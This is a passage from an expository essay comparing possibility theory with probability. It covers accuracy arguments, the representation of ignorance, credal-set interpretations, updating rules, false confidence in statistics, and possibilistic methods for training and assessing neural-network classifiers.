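With squared penalties, P(x) = x, so the numbers must be probabilities. With cubed penalties, P(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²). A person who thinks three causes are equally probable would give each about 0.41, because P(0.41) is about 1/3. Her numbers sum to 1.24, but P converts them to probabilities that sum to 1.

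Lindley concluded that Zadeh's possibility measures fail the test, as do belief functions, which are related measures that let evidence support a set of states without supporting any one of them. Goodman and colleagues found this too sweeping because some belief functions pass, such as those obtained by squaring every probability. These pass because they can be converted back into probabilities. Goodman and colleagues concede that possibility measures have no such conversion when penalties add up. An increasing conversion would have to give "s1" and "s1 or s2" the same probability and their negations different ones, which is impossible.

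They show instead that possibility can be a limit of measures that pass. If we combine the grades of separate states by the formula (xᵖ + yᵖ)^(1/p), then 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.8 when p = 1, about 0.63 when p = 2 and about 0.602 when p = 4. As p grows, the combined grade approaches 0.6, the larger of the two. They state this result only for grades that sum to at most 1 or are all below 1. The engineer's grades sum to 1.8 and include a 1, so the result doesn't apply to them.

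Their stronger objection is to adding penalties. They give other ways of combining penalties under which numbers can pass the test even though no conversion makes them probabilities. Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, shows that a modern form of the accuracy argument works without adding penalties. It still requires penalties to be strictly proper, meaning that anyone with probabilities expects her own numbers to receive a lower penalty than any others. Squared penalties have this property, but cubed penalties don't, since someone with a probability of 1/3 expects a lower penalty if she reports 0.41.

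The main dispute now is whether one may demand strict propriety. Pruss develops an observation by the philosopher John Norton that the condition favours probability from the start, and concludes that accuracy arguments give "some evidence for probabilism, but not very much". In 2025 Ajalloeian also judged the standard arguments question-begging for this reason, and improved Lindley's older argument to avoid the condition. Its more permissive conclusion is that a person's numbers are rational if and only if her scoring rule converts them into probabilities. The three 0.41s are therefore acceptable, but the engineer's possibility grades are not, provided higher numbers convert to higher probabilities. Molinari extends Lindley's result to some non-classical logics, where the converted numbers obey a form of probability modified to fit the logic.

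All these versions penalise the engineer for giving s1 a grade of 1 when s1 is false, as if she had predicted s1. She meant only that nothing she knew counted against it. They also score one number for each statement, whereas she uses two to describe what she knows. Someone who rejects Cox's requirement about negations can therefore reject this test too. The accuracy argument shows that possibility grades are poor forecasts, and nobody should use them that way.

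### Dividing up the unknown

Dubois and Prade's own objection to probability concerns ignorance. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a horse race gives a probability of 1/2 both to "horse 4 will win" and to "an even-numbered horse will win". Horse 4 is even-numbered, so the probability that some other even-numbered horse will win is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. This person is then certain that horses 2 and 6 will lose, despite knowing nothing about the race.

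A Bayesian would first ask how many horses are running. With eight horses and equal probabilities, horse 4 has a probability of 1/8, the even-numbered horses together have 1/2, and the contradiction disappears. But these probabilities depend on how one divides the alternatives. If the engineer knows nothing about the alarm, equal division gives s1, s2 and s3 a probability of 1/3 each. If she then learns that s3 covers two different faults, equal division gives each of the four causes 1/4, so the probability of s1 falls even though she has learned nothing about s1.

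Cheeseman considers a similar example with five "concepts" and replies that the division is arbitrary only because the concepts are meaningless. In a real problem, we use physical knowledge to decide which alternatives to treat equally. If we know only that a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, we should give equal probabilities to equal areas. The ocean is roughly diamond-shaped, so the ship is more likely to be at an equatorial latitude than at a polar one. If the ship then receives an order to move to a particular latitude, but we cannot make out which, we should give equal probabilities to the latitudes instead.

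This works for dice and oceans because their symmetries determine what to count. A list of faults has no such symmetry, and an engineer can describe a broken cable as one fault or as several. Dubois and Prade add that experts often don't know all the alternatives, and that it is hard to justify any particular probability for "all other possibilities". Cheeseman answers that no theory can give useful results for an undefined problem. Dubois and Prade respond that human experts do cope with partly undefined ones.

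A Bayesian need not divide probability equally among the states, and Cheeseman recommends unequal priors wherever there is relevant knowledge. For complete ignorance, though, possibility theory has the more stable representation, since its values do not depend on how one divides the states. But those values give the engineer no basis for favouring one state over another, so the engineer can only compare worst outcomes, as Wald's rule does, or best ones.

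### The untested coin

Dubois and Prade also compare an untested coin with one that landed heads in half of 1,000,000 tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both, but we know almost nothing about the first coin and a great deal about the second. They argue that a theory of knowledge should distinguish ignorance, which more evidence can reduce, from randomness, which it cannot.

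Bayesians reply that the same tosses change our beliefs about the two coins by different amounts. Suppose we start with a uniform prior for the untested coin, so that every long-run share of heads from 0 to 1 is equally probable. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Ten heads in a row therefore raise it from 1/2 to 11/12. The same ten heads raise the probability for the well-tested coin only to about 0.500005.

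Cheeseman illustrates this with a black box that produces decimal digits. Before seeing any output, we give the digit 7 a probability of 0.1. After seeing 10,000 digits, with each digit appearing 1,000 times, we still give it 0.1, but the standard deviation around that value has shrunk to about 0.003. He argues that the standard deviation matters only if we can gather more evidence before deciding. For a single immediate bet, we should make the same decision with either of the two coins. If we can toss a coin once before choosing a side, the toss raises our chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3 for the untested coin but barely changes it for the well-tested one.

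This answers the objection that probability cannot distinguish the coins, but it does not justify the uniform prior. Another prior also treats heads and tails alike but gives more weight to heavily biased coins, and under it ten heads raise the probability of heads on the next toss to 21/22. We still have to choose how to divide the alternatives, but the alternatives are now the possible biases instead of the outcomes.

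The coin example does not favour possibility theory over probability either. If heads and tails are equally plausible, maxitivity requires both to have possibility 1, whether or not anyone has tested the coin. Dubois and Prade distinguish the two coins by giving each side a degree of certainty of 0 for the untested coin and 0.5 for the well-tested one. The 0.5 values require a more general theory, because in possibility theory an event and its negation cannot both be partly certain. Possibility theory can distinguish the coins only by rating how plausible each possible bias is, as a Bayesian does.

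### Many parts that can fail

In engineering design, the drawback of giving up addition is clearer. Suppose a machine has 100 parts and stops if any of them fails. If each part has a 0.01 probability of failing and the failures are independent, the machine stops with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. With ten parts, the probability is about 0.10. If each part instead has a 0.01 possibility of failing, then by maxitivity the possibility that the machine stops is 0.01 in both cases.

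The figure of 0.63 depends on the parts failing independently. If a single faulty power supply caused all the failures, they would happen together and the probability would be 0.01. An engineer who cannot say how the failures are related should therefore distrust 0.63 as well. But if she has failure records and good reason to think the parts fail separately, she can use probability to calculate how much safer the ten-part machine is, while the possibility grades give her no reason to prefer it.

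## The case for reading possibility as a bound on probability

An engineer who cannot settle on one probability for each cause may still be able to set limits on the probabilities. She can read the possibility of an event as the highest probability it could have, given what she knows, and its necessity as the lowest. This answers Spohn's question about what the grades measure. They are upper limits on probability, and the limit for s2 is three times the limit for s3.

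### A set of probability distributions

The engineer's grades of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 are compatible with any probability distribution that gives no event a probability above its possibility. This requires only that s3 has a probability of at most 0.2 and that s2 and s3 together have at most 0.6. The distributions that meet both conditions form her credal set, which includes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) but not (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). As Dubois and Prade note, an event's highest and lowest probabilities in the set are exactly its Π and N. The probability of s1 therefore lies between 0.4 and 1.

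The limit on "s2 or s3" is 0.6, not 0.6 + 0.2, so the grades are a stronger claim than a separate limit for each state. Similarly, if an engineer knows only that each of the machine's 100 parts fails with a probability of at most 0.01, the probability that the machine stops could be as high as 1, because a different part might fail each time. If she gives the stoppage a possibility of 0.01, she claims that the probability that at least one part fails is at most 0.01. The statistician Peter Walley (1996) makes the same point in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* about two events that each have an upper probability of 1/2. The probability that at least one of them occurs could be as high as 1.

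One can also describe the bounds as prices for a ticket that pays 1 if an event occurs. N is the most the engineer would pay for the ticket, and Π is the least she would sell it for. She would buy a ticket on s1 for up to 0.4 but sell it only for 1. Walley, who credits this interpretation to Robin Giles, shows that such prices are always coherent, so nobody can use them to guarantee her a loss, as they could if she bought and sold at the same non-additive prices.

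### Converting to and from probabilities

We can calculate possibility grades directly from nested confidence intervals. Suppose an inspector is 50% confident that a crack is 4 to 6 mm long, 90% confident that it is 3 to 8 mm long, and certain that it is 1 to 12 mm long. If we treat each confidence level as a lower limit on probability, the grade of a length is 1 minus the highest confidence level among the intervals that exclude it.

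| Length | Intervals that exclude it | Possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | none | 1 |
| 7 mm | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 mm | 50% and 90% | 0.1 |
| 15 mm | all three | 0 |

Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, see an advantage in using a possibility distribution instead of a single interval, because the distribution keeps the whole family of intervals, one for each level. Statisticians usually choose the 95% level, but they could as well choose another.

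An engineer with good failure records can start from probabilities instead. If causes s1, s2 and s3 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, she adds to each cause's probability those of all the less probable causes, which gives the grades 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The grade of s2 must be at least 0.5 because "s2 or s3" has a probability of 0.5 and its possibility is the larger of the two grades. These are the lowest grades that rank the causes in the same order as their probabilities and keep every event's possibility at or above its probability.

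The conversion loses information. The probability of s1 estimated from the records is 0.5, but the grades allow anything from 0.5 to 1. Dubois and Prade consider the conversion useful when someone must combine statistics with information from another source that is available only as grades or words. An engineer with no such information should keep the probabilities.

If the same three numbers are someone's betting rates, Dubois and colleagues recommend wider grades of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. As with the two coins, equal rates can reflect either known frequencies or ignorance, so betting rates can overstate what a person knows. Dubois and colleagues assume that the person assigns weights to sets of causes and, when she has to bet, spreads each weight evenly within its set. Many assignments of weights produce the same rates, and the grades 1, 0.8 and 0.6 represent the least informative one. The formula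 in Baaj and Marquis (2026), *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data*, compares a cause's probability with each probability in the list, including its own, and adds up the smaller number from each comparison. For s2 this is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8.

The engineer can reverse this conversion. The grades 1, 0.6 and 0.2 correspond to a weight of 0.4 on s1 alone, 0.4 on "s1 or s2" and 0.2 on all three causes. If the engineer splits each weight evenly among the causes it covers, s1 gets 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.067 = 0.667, s2 gets 0.267 and s3 gets 0.067.

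### Choosing a repair

If the utilities of the engineer's three options are numbers whose sizes matter, the same weights give each option a range of expected utility. She finds the lowest value by placing each weight on the worst outcome in its set, and the highest by placing each weight on the best. For repair A, the lowest value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56.

| Act | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | With weights spread evenly | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
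|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 1 | 0.773 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.747 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

C beats B under every distribution in the credal set, but the engineer cannot rank A and C. Her grades allow s1 to be certain, in which case A is better by 0.2. They also allow s1 a probability of 0.4 and s2 a probability of 0.6, in which case C is better by 0.16. Spreading the weights evenly puts A narrowly first, but that ranking depends on a division of the weights that nothing she knows about the machine supports.

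In this example, ranking the acts by lowest expected utility gives the same order as the pessimistic criterion, and ranking them by highest expected utility gives the same order as the optimistic one. But the possibility of a wrecked machine affects C's lowest expected utility and not its pessimistic score. If the grade of s3 rose above 0.25, C would no longer beat B under every distribution, although C would still score higher on the pessimistic criterion until the grade reached 0.4.

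The credal set also separates repairs C and D, which tied under both possibilistic criteria. D has the higher expected utility under every distribution except the one that makes s1 certain. These gains depend on numerical utilities, which the possibilistic criteria were meant to avoid. An engineer choosing between A and C needs a further rule, such as preferring the act with the higher minimum.

### Walley's six criteria

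Walley compared possibility measures with three other theories, including Bayesian probability and his own preferred theory of coherent lower previsions, which sets limits on expected values as well as on probabilities. He used six criteria:

- The numbers have a clear interpretation.
- They can represent ignorance and imprecise judgments.
- The rules for combining and updating them have a justification.
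- One can check that judgments and conclusions are consistent.
- People can make the assessments that the theory requires.
- The computations are feasible.

He found that only Bayesian probability and lower previsions satisfy the criteria of interpretation, justified rules and consistency. Possibility measures do better on imprecision, since they can represent complete ignorance and vague words such as "young". They can be easy to compute with, because one grade per state determines everything else. But he found little guidance on how to choose the grades. Zadeh modelled the word "likely" by giving a probability of 0.8 the grade 0.9 in one example and 0.5 in the next.

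Walley argues that reading the grades as upper probabilities would supply the missing interpretation and make it possible to test the rules by checking whether the bounds are coherent. He still considers possibility measures too narrow for general use. Suppose someone thinks a football team has at most an even chance of winning, a draw is no more probable than a win, and a loss is no more probable than a draw. The highest probabilities these judgments allow are 1/2 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/3 for a loss. No possibility distribution can match these bounds, because it must give at least one outcome the grade 1.

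Independent evidence causes a similar problem. Suppose one witness reports event A and another reports event B, and each is reliable with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Both are reliable with probability 1/4, so the lower probability that both events occurred is 1/4. In possibility theory, however, the necessity of "A and B" is always the smaller of the two necessities, which here is 1/2, the same as for either event alone.

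Walley nevertheless expects possibility measures to be useful where experts express themselves in vague terms. Their narrowness also makes them simple. For ten states, a possibility distribution needs ten grades, whereas listing an upper probability for every event that is neither impossible nor certain takes 1,022 numbers. Dubois and Prade accept that the resulting credal sets are arguably too large, and mention Arnold Neumaier's "clouds", which use a pair of possibility distributions to describe smaller sets.

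### Learning that the cause is not s1

The bound reading has more trouble with new evidence. Suppose the engineer rules out s1 and updates every distribution in her credal set by the ordinary rule of probability. One of these distributions gives s1 a probability of 0.8, s2 0 and s3 0.2, so without s1 it makes s3 certain. Another gives s3 a probability of 0 and s2 some positive probability, so it makes s2 certain. The probability of s3 can now be anything from 0 to 1, and both remaining causes have possibility 1. Ruling out s1 has taken her from thinking s3 hardly plausible to having no opinion about it. The ordinal rule would have left the possibility of s3 at 0.2, and division would have raised it to 0.33.

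This happens whenever the evidence had necessity 0 beforehand, as "s2 or s3" did. Such evidence is common, because an event and its negation can't both have necessity above 0. Walley's example is a woman described as young, where the possibility grade is 1 for ages up to 15 and falls to 0 at 40. If we learn that she is at least 5, every age from 5 to just under 40 becomes fully possible. He concedes that division, which leaves the grades for those ages unchanged, is arguably more reasonable.

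He also suggests starting with more precise judgments. If the engineer could say that s2 has a probability of at least 0.1, the probability of s3 after the inspection would be at most 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. But a possibility distribution cannot express this judgment together with her others, because s2 would then need grade 1.

Dubois and Prade respond by distinguishing two tasks. They use division for *revision*, in which new information corrects someone's beliefs about the matter at hand. They update the whole credal set for *focusing*, in which someone applies general knowledge to a particular case. Suppose the grades summarise incomplete fault records for a fleet of machines. An engineer who finds that one machine does not have fault s1 learns nothing new about the fleet. She wants to know how often s3 is the cause among machines without s1, and the records may be too incomplete to determine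 this. If the grades instead describe her beliefs about this one machine, ruling out s1 gives her a reason to revise them.

The distinction explains why the two rules can coexist, but revision still needs a justification in terms of probability. Updating only the distributions that gave "s2 or s3" its highest probability, 0.6, yields the answer 0.33, because s3 can have probability at most 0.2. Division therefore discards the distributions under which the inspection result was more surprising, and an engineer who considers them just as credible has no reason to do so.

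### False confidence

Statisticians have another reason to consider bounds. In 2019, Balch, Martin and Ferson proved the false confidence theorem, which says that any method that turns data into a probability distribution over an unknown quantity will often give a high probability to some false hypothesis. No such method is therefore calibrated for every hypothesis. The false hypothesis may be trivial, such as the claim that a length lies outside a tiny interval around its true value. Their paper uses satellite collisions as an example where the false hypothesis matters.

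Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres pass within 20 metres of each other, and the best estimate is a direct hit. If the tracking error has a standard deviation of 10 metres in each of the two relevant directions, the computed probability of a collision is about 0.86. With a standard deviation of 200 metres it is 0.005, and with 2,000 metres it is 0.00005. Noisier tracking spreads the probability over a wider area, so less of it falls inside the 20-metre circle. With a standard deviation of 200 metres, the computed probability of a safe pass is at least 0.995 whatever the data, even for satellites on a collision course.

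A Bayesian can reply that most passes are safe. If true positions were spread evenly, about 1 in 200 passes with this estimate would end in a collision, so 0.005 would be correct on average. That probability could also justify a manoeuvre, given the cost of losing a satellite. In *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*, the statistician Ryan Martin and two colleagues agree that a correct prior makes Bayesian inference reliable, but consider it unrealistic to assume that the prior is correct. The two sides disagree over whether a method must work well for satellites that are about to collide, or only on average over all passes.

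One example is a straight line fitted to 25 noisy observations. The true line crosses zero at −3, and the false hypothesis is that it crosses somewhere above −1. In 1,000 simulated data sets, a standard Bayesian analysis gave this hypothesis a probability above 0.6 about 90% of the time. A probability of 0.6 is not strong confidence, but it still favours the wrong answer. The analysis used a default prior, so the result is not evidence against Bayesian analyses that use real prior knowledge about the line.

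### Grades with a guarantee

Martin's alternative is to compute possibility grades from the data in two steps. The first step measures how well each candidate value fits the data compared with the best-fitting value. The second asks how often data generated by that candidate would fit it no better than the actual data do. That frequency is the candidate's grade:

π(θ) = probability, if θ is true, that new data fit θ no better than the observed data do.

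The true value then gets a grade of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of data sets, and the same holds for every other threshold. So the values with grades above 0.05 form a 95% confidence set. A false hypothesis gets a necessity of 0.95 or more in at most 5% of data sets, which limits false confidence.

If the satellites are estimated to hit each other directly, a collision has possibility 1, however large the tracking error. If the estimate is instead a miss by 500 metres, the possibility is 0.06 with a tracking error of 200 metres and 0.97 with an error of 2,000 metres, so poor tracking now makes a collision harder to rule out. But an operator cannot decide from these grades alone whether to use fuel on a manoeuvre. At an error of 2,000 metres, the necessity of a collision is 0 and its possibility is close to 1, so the bounds on expected loss are very wide.

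The guarantee does not always make the answers less precise. For a regression with a fixed list of variables, Martin and colleagues obtain the same confidence sets for the coefficients as the standard textbook method. But an analyst may lose precision when she wants to know about one feature of the model, such as where the line crosses zero. She can give each point the highest grade among all the lines that cross there. Computing new grades for that feature generally gives more precise answers but takes more work.

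Their 2025 study extends the method to choosing which variables to include. Adding variables always improves the fit, so an analyst needs a reason to prefer simpler models. A Bayesian must supply a prior for the coefficients of every model, whereas Martin and colleagues need only a possibility distribution over the models, such as one that lowers the grade with each added variable. They can leave the coefficients unrestricted. The guarantee then covers every prior compatible with that distribution, but an analyst who wrongly assumes that the true model is simple loses it.

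### Training neural networks

Baaj and Marquis use credal sets to train classifiers on ambiguous examples. Each training example comes with possibility grades for the classes instead of one correct label. These grades define a set of acceptable probability distributions, which must respect the bounds given by the grades and rank the classes in the same order as the grades do. If the network's prediction is in the set, there is no penalty. Otherwise, training moves the prediction towards the nearest distribution in the set. Baaj and Marquis report that this can improve predictions, including on sentence pairs whose meaning human annotators disagreed about.

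Others use possibility theory to detect when a network's predictions are unreliable. An ordinary classifier can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) grade each setting of a network's parameters by how well it fits the training data. A prediction's grade is the highest grade of any setting that produces it. Finding that maximum exactly is infeasible, so they train a network to approximate it, assuming that a large network's prediction for one training example can change without affecting its predictions for the others. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory behind the measure of error used in this approximation.

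Ni and colleagues tested the method on several image collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images in 10 and 100 classes) and CUB (photographs of 200 bird species). They also measured how well it separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, such as house numbers or places. The baselines included F-EDL, a recent method in which a network estimates the evidence for each class, and ensembles, which combine several networks. All scores run from 0 to 100.

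| Test | Possibilistic network | F-EDL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 92.0 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10: detecting house numbers | 91.7 | 91.2 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100: accuracy | 70.9 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100: detecting house numbers | 73.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| CUB: accuracy | 56.0 | 42.5 | 52.6 |
| CUB: detecting scenes of places | 59.4 | 37.8 | 47.2 |

The advantage is clearest on the birds, although a related method, R-EDL, came closer there, with 51.8 for accuracy and 55.7 for detection. On CIFAR-10, the lead over F-EDL in detecting house numbers is smaller than the variation between training runs, and on CIFAR-100 F-EDL did better. The possibilistic network's uncertainty also fell steadily as it received more training data, whereas the uncertainty of the original evidence-based method sometimes rose.

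Possibility theory may not fully explain these results. The training procedure includes a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes, and without it the average detection score on the birds fell from 72.2 to 53.7. Ni and colleagues justify the penalty by the principle of not committing to more than the evidence supports, but the maximum rule does not require the penalty. They also omit Martin's second step, so their grades do not carry his guarantee against false confidence.
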